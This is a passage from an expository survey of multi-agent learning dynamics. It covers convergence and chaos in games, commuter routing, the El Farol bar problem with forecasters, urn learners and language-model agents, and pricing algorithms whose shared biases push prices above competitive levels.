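x(next) = (1 − ημ)x + ηky

y(next) = (1 − ημ)y − ηkx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by (1 − ημ)² + (ηk)². This is below 1, and the players converge, if

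η < 2μ/(μ² + k²)

The table uses k = 4 and the same learning rate as before, 0.025.

| Curvature, μ | Highest safe learning rate | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | +0.25% |
| 1 | 0.118 | −2.0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | −9.4% |

Two forecasters can face the same interaction. Suppose the first forecasts a quantity equal to k times the second's forecast, and the second forecasts a quantity equal to −k times the first's. If each takes stop-gradient steps on half its squared error, the updates are

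f₁(next) = (1 − η)f₁ + ηkf₂

f₂(next) = (1 − η)f₂ − ηkf₁

These are the penalised players' updates with μ = 1. Squared error already has the curvature that the penalty adds, while a matching-pennies payoff is linear in the player's own probability. This is why, with small enough steps, the forecasters settle and the unpenalised players don't. The difference disappears once the players have a penalty. Some rewards are curved without one, such as a firm's profit in the cobweb market, where a cost of 3q² gave a curvature of 6.

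In matching pennies, any positive μ is enough to return the pair to even odds because one player wins when the other loses. If Ben also won when the sides matched, both updates would have a plus sign, and the pair would return to even odds only if μ were greater than k. With a weaker penalty, they would settle where both favor heads or both favor tails.

### Rock-paper-scissors with paid ties

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) simulates reward learners playing rock-paper-scissors with infinitely small learning steps, which removes the outward spiral that finite steps cause. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. When ties score 0, the players' strategies follow orderly loops that never reach the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time.

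Chaos appeared when a tie gave one player a reward of ε and the other −ε. Sato and colleagues compare this to two broadcasters competing for a time slot, where viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, and one company makes the better programme in every category. They measured how quickly nearby paths separated for five starting points. None of the five paths was chaotic at ε = 0, three were at 0.25, and four were at 0.5. In the fastest case, a small difference doubled about every 11 units of time. Chaotic and orderly paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce.

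The chaos left each player's average payoff at the equilibrium level but made payoffs vary more from round to round. A reward learner that moved in orderly loops would lose to an opponent who could forecast its play. Sato and colleagues therefore conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, where neither could forecast the other.

These players never forgot old payoffs. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports that players who do forget them can reach the equilibrium in a nearly zero-sum game, but chaos remains possible when the two players' payoffs from a tie add up to more than zero. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) found that errors in learning can control chaos and lead players to the Nash equilibrium, though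 the same model can also cycle or become chaotic.

### Games with random payoffs

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games at random, giving each player 50 moves to choose from. Each player keeps a score for every move. After each round, every score loses a fraction α of its value and gains what the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The player then picks moves with probabilities proportional to e raised to β times the score, so a larger β makes the player favour high-scoring moves more strongly.

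Learning usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. It usually failed to settle when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. The most complicated motion occurred when payoffs were moderately opposed and memory was long. In one chaotic run, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts in which the player used it often. Total payoffs also alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, a pattern Galla and Farmer compare to the volatility of financial markets.

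Games with random payoffs are a reasonable guide to what to expect from a game with no known structure, but many real games have structure that helps learning. Galla and Farmer also note that α and β, as estimated from experiments with people, are near or inside the chaotic region. Most of those experiments used much smaller games, so they are weak evidence that people would behave chaotically in complicated ones.

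*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the analysis to random games in which every player's payoff depends on everyone's moves. In games with many possible moves, the range of learning parameters that leads to a stable point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

### How much exploration is enough

In the smooth version of Q-learning that the theorems below cover, the estimate Q of each action's reward moves toward the latest reward at learning rate α:

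Q(next) = (1 − α)Q + α × reward

The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its estimate for that action and T is the exploration rate. When T is near zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and when T is very high, it chooses almost at random. Galla and Farmer's players follow the same rule with T = α/β once their scores are rescaled, so players who never forget have an exploration rate of zero. This explains why short memory helped the players settle.

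Exploration supplies the missing curvature. In the limit of small steps, a Q-learner behaves like a reward learner that also receives a bonus for spreading its choices, equal to T times their entropy, a standard measure of randomness. With two actions, the bonus has a curvature of at least 4T. Putting μ = 4T into the condition for matching pennies shows that Q-learning converges near the equilibrium if

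α < 2T²/(1 + T²)

With T = 0.1, the learning rate must be below about 0.02.

With the bonus, the agents settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where each action's probability is proportional to e^(reward/T) given that everyone else chooses by the same rule. This is the same as the Nash equilibrium in matching pennies, but in most games it approaches a Nash equilibrium only as T falls toward zero.

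Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that Q-learning with infinitely small steps reaches a single equilibrium in any game with N players and finitely many actions if every player's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

Here δ is the most that one opponent can change the reward for any of an agent's actions by switching its own action. If δ is 1 and there are ten players, T must exceed 9. An agent choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by one point then picks the better one only 53% of the time, so the guarantee holds only when the agents nearly ignore their rewards.

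The condition is sufficient but often much stronger than necessary. In matching pennies it requires T > 2, although any positive T works when steps are small enough. The theorem also assumes that agents update every action's estimate using what that action would have earned. A program that receives only the reward for the action it took has less information to learn from, and its estimates are noisier.

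Learners that settle can receive lower payoffs than learners that cycle. In two three-player games that Hussain and colleagues simulated, more exploration stopped the cycling but lowered the players' combined average payoff. The same tendency appeared on average across 35 random games, though not in every one. They also proved that when payoffs come from pairwise interactions, learners can cycle forever and still receive at least as much in total as at equilibrium, provided that their average strategies converge to the equilibrium and their total regret per round approaches zero.

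### Neighbours matter more than numbers

An agent in a large group may interact with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, placed agents on a network where each plays a two-player game with every neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. They replaced N − 1 in the earlier condition with the agent's number of neighbours. If every link carries the same game, a tighter condition is

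T > ½σ × (spectral radius of the network)

The network's matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The number σ measures how far the payoffs of linked agents are from cancelling. It is zero when every link is a zero-sum game, and then any positive exploration rate is enough, however many agents there are.

One of their test games is based on a three-action game that Lloyd Shapley used in 1964 to show that learning can fail to converge. The test game has σ = 2, so the exploration rate must exceed the spectral radius.

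| Network | 15 agents | 150 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, with two neighbours each | 2 | 2 |
| Star, with one agent linked to all others | 3.7 | 12.2 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 14 | 149 |

In simulations, the lowest exploration rate that led to convergence stayed constant as the ring network grew, but it rose in proportion to the number of agents in the fully linked network.

For Mahrous and Di Pietro's retrained predictors, a long ring was also as stable as a short one. But their matrix recorded only the size of each influence, while σ also depends on whether linked agents have opposing interests.

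Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the result to random networks and simulated Q-learning with ordinary, finite steps. Their agents played a network version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties carry a payoff, and each pair had the same fixed chance of being linked. With a 5% chance, learning could settle at exploration rates below 2 even with more than 150 agents, but with a 75% chance it could fail to settle with as few as 25. On average, an agent has about seven neighbours in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one.

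Leonte and colleagues saw the same pattern in games whose payoffs varied from link to link, which their theorem doesn't cover. But if the chance of a link stays fixed, adding agents still adds neighbours, so a growing group remains stable at a given exploration rate only if its designers limit the number of links per agent. Leonte and colleagues suggest that in a robot swarm, this could be done by shortening the robots' communication range.

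Exploration rates can also fall during training. Hussain and colleagues propose starting with high rates, waiting for the group to settle, and then lowering the rate of whichever agent could gain most by switching to its best action. These steps repeat until learning no longer settles, and the procedure then returns the last equilibrium it found. In tests on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, this generally brought the group closer to a Nash equilibrium. The procedure needs a central coordinator, so the agents no longer learn entirely on their own.

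### Commuters with two roads

Congestion games ought to be easier for learners, because their interests are closely aligned. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large crowd of commuters who choose between two roads each day. A road's travel cost is proportional to its traffic. Every commuter sees both costs and updates by multiplicative weights. If x is the share of traffic on the first road and b is its share at equilibrium, then

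x(next) = x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − b)))

The number a combines the total traffic, the slopes of the two costs and the learning rate, and it doubles when the traffic doubles. Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the crowd settles only if a is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 when the equilibrium is an even split. In that case, if the two cost slopes add up to 1 and the learning rate is 1%, the crowd can settle with up to about 800 units of traffic.

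Above the limit, too many commuters leave the crowded road at once and the other road becomes crowded. With an even split at equilibrium, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of the reaction, a | Share on the first road | Average cost, compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Settles at 50% | The same |
| 10 | Alternates between 14% and 86% | 50% higher |
| 20 | Alternates between about 1% and 99% | 97% higher |

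Chotibut and colleagues proved that if the roads differ, so that the equilibrium isn't an even split, chaos appears once a is large enough. In every case, the first road's share still averages exactly b over time. Yearly traffic averages would therefore show the equilibrium even if commuters were losing time almost every day.

The equation for the commuters is the same as the one for Piliouras and Yu's predictors, with b = 0.7 and a in place of their u. The predictors minimise squared prediction error and the commuters minimise travel cost, but both become unstable at the same value and follow the same irregular path beyond it.

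Curvature alone can't prevent this. A single commuter's expected travel time is linear in that commuter's own probability of choosing a route, but the crowd as a whole has a bowl-shaped potential function, as Piliouras and Yu's predictors do. Large steps overshoot the bottom of the bowl. A shrinking learning rate would eventually cure the overshooting if traffic stayed constant, but Chotibut and colleagues point out that the crowd can remain chaotic if traffic grows fast enough to offset the smaller steps.

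Real commuters don't all start with the same habits or learn at the same speed. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allows both to vary and still proves that fast learning leads to chaos when the two costs differ. The population's average choice converges to the equilibrium over time, but an individual's average may not. Unlike the chaos in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, this chaos makes everyone worse off on average. In the paper's simulations, chaotic traffic sometimes cost less than a regular cycle.

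*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) examines chaotic dynamics in populations of risk-sensitive learners.

### Vehicles that learn their routes

Self-driving vehicles could face this problem on real roads. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated a road system that at first had only human drivers, each trying to minimise their own travel time. They then introduced vehicles that chose routes by reinforcement learning and compared several strategies for them. *RouteRL* (2025), a simulation framework for such experiments, adds models of how human drivers choose and adapt, partly to test whether coordinated fleets could exploit those drivers.

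Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, report that even in trivial cases, vehicles trained with standard algorithms often failed to converge to an optimal solution or needed long training. Human drivers sometimes had longer journeys as a result. Central control improved convergence in some cases, but it would require travellers to reveal their destinations.

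More training in simulation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no accurate model of human route choice exists. Training on real streets could disrupt traffic, and people would change their routes in response to the vehicles, so the behavior the vehicles were learning about would keep changing. Vehicles trained to forecast travel times would face the same difficulty.

Vehicles that settle may still settle on poor routes. Suppose ten vehicles can take either a motorway, which always takes 20 minutes, or a narrow road, which takes 2 minutes for every vehicle on it. If each vehicle minimises its own travel time, nine or ten end up on the narrow road, and the ten travel times add up to 182 or 200 minutes. With five vehicles on each road, the total would be 150 minutes.

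A different reward can produce the better split. Suppose each vehicle's penalty also includes the delay it causes others. The fifth vehicle to join the narrow road then has a penalty of 18 minutes: 10 for its own journey and 2 for each of the other four vehicles. That is less than the 20 minutes the motorway takes, so it joins the narrow road. The sixth would have a penalty of 22, so it takes the motorway. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) argues for rewards of this kind, and *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) extends the argument to roads shared with human drivers.

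## A crowded bar: choosing by forecast and choosing by past reward

Commuters who all avoid a busy road can crowd the other one. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) poses a simpler problem of the same sort, named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go, and those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people are there. They can't find out the others' plans and know only how many people went in past weeks.

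Suppose all 100 people relied on the same forecast. They would all go if it were below 60, and nobody would go if it were 60 or more. The feedback is negative, with attendance dropping from 100 to 0 once the forecast reaches 60, so no shared forecast can come true.

### Choosing by forecast

Arthur therefore gave people different forecasting rules. If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, some of these rules would give the following advice:

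| Rule | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | Stay home |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 65 | Stay home |
| Always 67 | 67 | Stay home |

Arthur wrote several dozen rules and gave each simulated person a random handful, such as 6, 12 or 23. Each person acts on whichever of their rules has lately been most accurate. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, gives the formula for scoring a rule:

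new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × |forecast − attendance|

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old errors lose weight in a rule's score, and each person acts on the forecast of the rule with the lowest score. These people are prediction-trained agents because the score depends only on forecast errors, not on whether they enjoyed the evening.

Average attendance converged to 60 in all of Arthur's experiments, whichever rules people received. On average, 60% of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and 40% forecast more, but which rules were in use kept changing. Arthur explains the balance informally. If 70% of the rules in use kept forecasting more than 60 people, only 30 people would go. Rules that forecast about 30 would then become the most accurate, and more people would start going. This argument requires a reasonable variety of rules, because if every rule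 forecast fewer than 60, everyone would always go.

Attendance kept fluctuating around 60. Arthur plotted 100 weeks of attendance but did not give a standard deviation. For comparison, if each person had an independent 60% chance of going, the standard deviation would be √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9 people, and more than 60 people would turn up on 46% of nights.

Later models show that adaptive players can do better or worse than this. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and the smaller side wins. Each player has a few lookup tables that give a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and follows the table that would have won most often. Moro's *The Minority Game* reviews simulations in which the players' memory affected how much the number on each side swung between rounds. A table that covers the last m rounds has 2^m entries. When 2^m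 is small compared with the number of players, many players react alike and the losing side is much larger than half. The swings are smallest, and below the level of random choice, when 2^m is about half the number of players. For 101 players, that means a memory of five or six rounds.

De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, describe a similar model of the bar with 60 places. Average attendance settled at 60 if the tables told people to go on roughly the right share of nights, and attendance fluctuated less as memory lengthened. Under those conditions, replacing the attendance record with random numbers that everyone could see made little difference, so the record seems to have been useful mainly as a shared signal.

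### Choosing by past reward

Whitehead studied the same bar with people who learn only from their own rewards, so someone who stays home doesn't need to know what the bar was like. Staying home has a fixed positive payoff. A pleasant evening at the bar has a higher payoff, and a crowded one has a lower but still positive payoff. Each person keeps an urn of green balls for going and red balls for staying home. They draw a ball, act on it, put it back, and add more balls of that colour in proportion to the payoff.

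Whitehead proved that, with probability one, this learning converges to a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each person always makes the same choice. With 60 places, 60 people become regulars and 40 stay away. The theorem requires that everyone starts with some balls of each colour and that the bar has at least two fewer places than there are people. Everyone can start out identical, and chance then determines which of about 10²⁸ possible groups of 60 become the regulars.

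A two-person example shows how they separate. The bar is pleasant only for someone who is there alone. Going alone adds 3 balls, staying home adds 2, and going when the other person is there adds 1. Carla starts with 6 green and 4 red balls, and Dan starts with 4 green and 6 red.

Dan is at the bar 40% of the time, so Carla earns 2.2 balls on average by going, more than by staying home. Carla is there 60% of the time, so Dan earns only 1.8 by going, less than by staying home. After one night, Carla's chance of going averages 60.2% and Dan's 39.5%, so the gap has widened. If both went half the time, going and staying home would earn the same on average, but the first lucky evening would shift their chances away from half.

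The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not the time needed to reach it. Sorting can be very slow because each new ball changes the odds less as the urn fills. By a rough calculation that ignores luck, Carla and Dan would need about 100 nights to move from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%. Reaching 90% and 10% would take thousands more.

### Counting one's own place

Now suppose that Carla and Dan choose by forecast, and that so far Carla has gone every week and Dan has stayed home, so attendance has always been 1. The rule "same as last week" has been perfectly accurate for both of them. Using it, they both forecast one person, which is not a crowd, so both go and attendance is 2. The next week both forecast two people and stay home. Attendance then swings between 2 and 0 until another rule becomes more accurate, and when they adopt that rule, they break the pattern that made it accurate.

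The same would happen in the large bar if 59 regulars went every week. The rules that repeat an earlier week's attendance would all forecast 59, so the people at home would go too.

Dan's forecast was accurate as long as he stayed home, but it didn't count Dan himself. One person adds little to a crowd of 100, but when attendance is near the threshold, one more can make the bar too crowded. Reward learning accounts for this automatically, because whenever Dan goes, his payoff depends on an attendance that includes him.

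A forecaster can also account for their own attendance. If Carla and Dan each forecast how many other people will go and then add themselves, Carla expects to be alone and Dan expects a crowd, so she keeps going and he keeps staying home.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved a general result of this kind for a game in which entering a market pays less the more people enter, and staying out pays a fixed amount. They analysed urn learning and fictitious play, in which people respond to what others have done in the past. In their version of fictitious play, each person credits each option with what it would have paid that round, including the effect of their own entry. Both methods lead to sorting with probability one, apart from occasional random choices under fictitious play. The proofs assume that the market's capacity is not a whole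 number, which rules out ties, and that fictitious play responds strongly enough to differences in payoff.

| Learner | What the score measures | Counts own place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's forecasters | Error in forecasting total attendance | No | Keep switching |
| Minority-game players | Whether each table's advice matched the winning side | No | Keep switching |
| Fictitious play | What each option would have paid | Yes | Sort |
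| Urn learners | What the chosen option paid | Yes | Sort |

The results match the "own place" column better than they match the difference between forecasting and reward. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because minority-game players must choose among randomly drawn tables, while urn learners can settle on always going.

### Six people and room for two

Duffy and Hopkins also tested sorting with 54 students in nine groups of six, and each group played 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid $8 + 2 × (2.1 − m), where m was the number of entrants. Two entrants received $8.20 each, but three received $6.20 each. In a sorted group, two people always enter and four never do. If everyone randomised in the same way, each would enter 22% of the time.

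The groups differed in what participants learned after each round. The table averages the three groups in each condition. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in how often people entered. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if the same two people share all the entries.

| What participants learned | Entrants, last 50 rounds | Standard deviation, last 50 rounds | Gini coefficient, last 10 rounds |
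|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Payoff rule and number of entrants | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Payoff rule and who entered | 2.09 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| *Theory: sorted group* | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| *Theory: everyone randomises equally* | 1.32 | 1.02 | 0 |

The groups that could see who entered came closest to sorting. One sorted permanently in round 54 and another in round 85, while the third was sorted for only seven rounds. Participants who saw only their own payoffs approached sorting near the end, and came closer to it than those who also knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants.

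Neither learning model predicts that seeing who entered should matter. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that some people entered repeatedly to gain a reputation as entrants. In the group that sorted first, three people competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 over one ten-round stretch before one of them gave up. With only three groups per condition, the evidence for any difference in speed is limited.

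The information participants had also changed what they seemed to learn from. Those who saw only their own payoffs entered more often if entering had paid them well. Those who knew the payoff rule also responded to what entering would have paid in the rounds they sat out, as in fictitious play. Both kinds of learning moved groups toward sorting, which is further evidence that sorting doesn't depend on learning from realized reward alone.

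### Who gets a place

In the large bar, average attendance can't distinguish forecasters from reward learners:

| Group of 100 people, 60 places | Average attendance | Standard deviation | How often each person goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's forecasters | 60 | Not reported | Varies over time |
| Independent choices with a 60% chance | 60 | 4.9 | 60% of weeks |
| Reward learners after sorting | 60 | 0 | 60 people always, 40 never |

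Sorting fills the bar without crowding it, but the same 40 people never go. They are no worse off than at the equilibrium where everyone randomises, because at that equilibrium going to the bar is worth no more on average than staying home. In Duffy and Hopkins's experiment, the two regular entrants would earn 20 cents more per round under sorting than if everyone randomised, and the other four would earn $8 either way.

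The six participants could have shared the benefit by taking turns as the only entrant. Each would have averaged about $8.37 per round, but no group did this. Arthur's forecasters do switch, but they may not benefit equally, since someone whose rules usually forecast a crowd would seldom go. Arthur did not report how often each person went.

### Language models at the bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Agents moved one square at a time and exchanged messages with others nearby. Their prompt contained no task, reward or attendance figures, but most went to the bar. Over ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12.

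Agents inside the bar chose to stay where they were 42.4% of the time when it was crowded, compared with 76.5% when it was comfortable. Agents outside chose to stay where they were 81.2% of the time when the bar was crowded, compared with 39.0% when it was comfortable. Takata and colleagues interpret the increase among agents outside as waiting for the crowd to thin. But those agents received no direct report of crowding and could not exchange messages with agents inside. The increase may partly reflect timing, since the bar filled up later in the runs, after the agents keenest to enter had gone in.

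Some agents never entered, and those who had been inside longer were more likely to stay once the bar became crowded. This looks a little like sorting, but no reward reinforced it. When the researchers changed the bar to a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before entering, so associations from the model's training probably explain part of the behaviour. These agents resemble neither forecasters trained on error nor reward learners.

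Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave language models an explicit goal. Groups of three or four agents shared one or two places for 30 to 100 rounds. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or for staying home when there was a crowd, and otherwise lost a point. The prompt gave the capacity, the recent attendance and the agent's own results, and often a personality. With four agents and two places, attendance exceeded capacity at these rates:

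| Agents | Rounds over capacity |
|---|---|
| Random choice with a 50% chance of going | 31.25% |
| Smaller models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | 53.8% |
| Larger models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson caution that personalities and the amount of added randomness also varied between runs, so model size may not explain the gap. Some of their figures also conflict. They classify 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents as a type that contributed to overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. Overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that agents contributed in at least 54% of rounds on average.

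Random choice is also a demanding standard for agents trying to win points. If all four randomised at the equilibrium of this game, each would go about 65% of the time and together they would exceed capacity in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. Even permanent overload can be an equilibrium. If three agents always go, none of them gains by staying home, because the bar would then have room, and staying home when there is room also loses a point. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the overload without any failure of reasoning.

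Personality had a large effect. With three agents and one place, groups of cautious agents exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. Each agent going too often could explain the optimists' result, since three independent agents that each went 79% of the time would exceed capacity at the same rate. Mori and Johnson suggest that models overload the system because they reason alike, but the measured correlations in the optimists' groups were close to zero. Even a small correlation can have a large effect in a bigger group. If every pair among N agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of attendance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so in a bar with 100 people, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation from 4.9 to about 16.

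Across all 43 runs, nearly half the agents belonged to a type that went to the bar in about 85% of rounds, and a quarter belonged to a type that went in only 20%. The second type's longest wait for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. These lasting differences resemble sorting, but the prompts created some of them. Cautious prompts, for example, produced the second type 58% of the time. In Whitehead's model, such differences emerge even among people who start out identical.

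The prompt gave the models reward as their goal, but Mori and Johnson suggest that they often extrapolated from recent attendance, for example by expecting an empty bar after two quiet rounds. In that respect the models were closer to Arthur's forecasters than to urn learners, although they did not track how accurate each forecasting rule had been. Their weights stayed fixed, and they typically received only the last five to ten attendance figures, whereas an urn retains the effect of every past reward.

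## Sellers that forecast demand and sellers trained on profit

Pricing software often leaves competitors out of its demand forecasts. A common kind of program uses past sales to estimate how many customers buy at each of the seller's own prices, then charges the price that would earn the most if the estimate were right. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study sellers that repeat these two steps every period.

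The demand estimate is trained to predict, and a fixed calculation turns it into a price, much as the computer in the cobweb market turned forecasts into production. Other programs keep no demand curve and learn directly which prices brought more profit. Both kinds of seller can end up charging more than the Nash price, the usual competitive benchmark when a few firms set prices.

### What a missing rival does to the estimate

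In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price) units. Baek and colleagues use this demand in their two-seller simulations. The Nash price is 2/3, at which each seller earns 0.444. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is 1, at which each earns 0.5.

Suppose each seller has tried the prices 0.6 and 0.8 equally often and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. The line depends on what the rival was doing at the time:

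| How the two prices moved | Average sales at 0.6 | Average sales at 0.8 | Fitted demand | Price chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.5p | 1.00 |
| Independently | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.35 − p | 0.675 |
| In opposite directions | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.7 − 1.5p | 0.567 |

A seller that raises its price by 0.2 loses 0.2 units if its rival's price stays the same. If the rival raises its price too, the seller loses only 0.1 units and underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, an error called omitted-variable bias. When the two prices move independently, the seller estimates the slope of demand correctly, and its chosen price of 0.675 is the best reply to the rival's average price of 0.7.

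Once both sellers charge 1, each sells 0.5 units, exactly as its fitted line predicts. Refitting therefore changes nothing, and the pair is at a performatively stable point. If one seller alone cut its price to 0.75, it would earn 0.5625, more than the 0.5 it earns now. But its model predicts that the cut would earn only 0.469, so the seller keeps its price at 1.

More generally, suppose the two sellers' past prices have the same average and spread and a correlation of ρ. When both charge 2/(3 − ρ), neither seller's model gives it a reason to change its price. This is the Nash price when ρ is 0, 0.8 when ρ is 0.5, and the monopoly price when ρ is 1.

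### Where such sellers end up

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, found that the long-run price of two such sellers could be below, at or above the Nash price, depending on how they started. The price also depends on what the sellers already know. In the example, sellers that know the true slope and estimate only the level of demand can't mistake the effect of a rival's price rise for customer loyalty, and they end at a price of 2/3. Sellers that know demand would be 1 if both prices were zero, and estimate only the slope, see sales of 1 − 0.5p whenever they charge the same price p. They therefore choose the monopoly price.

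Baek and colleagues object that this result shows which prices can last, but not which ones to expect. For the case where sellers know neither the level nor the slope, Cooper and colleagues chose a short price history for each target price that would keep the sellers at that price. Baek and colleagues instead start the sellers with a period of independent random prices, which should give each seller an unbiased estimate of the slope.

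The bias comes back anyway. If both sellers experiment around 0.5, each finds that its best reply is about 0.625 and raises its price. Because both prices rose at the same time, demand looks less sensitive to price in the sellers' records, so both raise their prices again. Baek and colleagues proved that neither seller can be the first to reverse direction, so the correlation between their prices persists.

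They also worked out where prices end up when sellers experiment around the same average price, in the limit where the experiments are small and the run after them is long. Sellers that start below the Nash price rise to the monopoly price, while those that start between the two stay where they are. In 2,500 simulated runs with both averages at 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter stayed near it and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. Wider experiments pulled prices back toward the competitive level, because they gave each seller more price changes that its rival did not share.

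To test a more realistic market, Baek and colleagues simulated 801 Boston rental homes, each with its own pricing program. They used an existing estimate of how renters choose, and set the landlords' costs so that the observed rents were the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist would have charged about 25% more. The median rent was above the Nash level for most starting points after 50 periods of experiments and 450 of estimate-then-optimize pricing. When experiments began 20% above or below the Nash level, rents typically exceeded that level within five periods of estimate-then-optimize pricing. Because the researchers assumed that actual rents were competitive, the simulation can't show whether real landlords overcharge.

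### Sellers that never stop experimenting

Baek and colleagues' sellers experiment only at the start. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) has sellers keep experimenting by adding a small random amount to every price. If these amounts shrink over time, many long-run prices are possible, and most simulated pairs of sellers whose amounts shrank on the same schedule settled above the Nash price. If the amounts don't shrink, the independent variation eventually outweighs the shared movements, and prices converge to the Nash level. The proof requires a lot of experimentation relative to the rivals' influence, but simulations converged even when they fell short of that requirement by a factor of 10 to 100.

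Wu and Zeevi therefore describe the high prices as failures to learn and doubt that they would last. A seller that experiments much more than its rivals estimates its own slope correctly and can profit from their mistakes. The rivals then have a reason to experiment more too. A seller can do better still by including its rivals' prices in its demand model. It then reaches the Nash profit without having to keep experimenting heavily, and Wu and Zeevi show that this choice pays whatever the others do.

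Their comparison assumes that sellers who ignore their rivals keep experimenting at a constant rate. Two such sellers earn slightly less than the Nash profit, but two who both stop early may earn close to the monopoly profit. The two papers describe the same price behavior but differ on how long firms would keep earning such high profits. Experimenting costs too little to give firms much reason to stop. In the two-seller example, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 cost 0.0025 per period, about half a percent of the Nash profit. But a firm that already earns more than the Nash profit may see no reason to look for a problem.

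### The same bias without a demand curve

A seller can make this mistake without estimating demand. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated pairs of sellers that learn only from their own profit. Each seller tracks the average profit from every price it has tried and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often. It then charges the price with the highest total. This method is called an upper confidence bound algorithm, and a monopolist using it is certain to find its best price eventually.

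The sellers chose among 91 prices between $0.10 and $1.00 for two million periods. The Nash price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80. Hansen and colleagues varied only the size of the random shocks to profit, and ran 500 simulations at each size:

| Largest shock to profit | Median long-run price | Runs with prices less than 1 cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | $0.47 | 3% |
| ±2.5 | $0.48 | 7% |
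| ±1 | $0.64 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | $0.70 | 54% |
| ±0.1 | $0.75 | 69% |

Markets with little noise ended with higher prices because the two programs ran the same experiments at the same time. In a simple example with two possible prices and no noise, each seller tries both prices once in the first two periods. Whichever order they choose, their records are then identical, so they always charge the same price from the third period onward. They learn that they earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. If they chose opposite orders, each undercut the other once, but this never happens again, and later results outweigh that one in each seller's average. Large shocks make their records differ, so the sellers experiment at different times and discover that undercutting pays.

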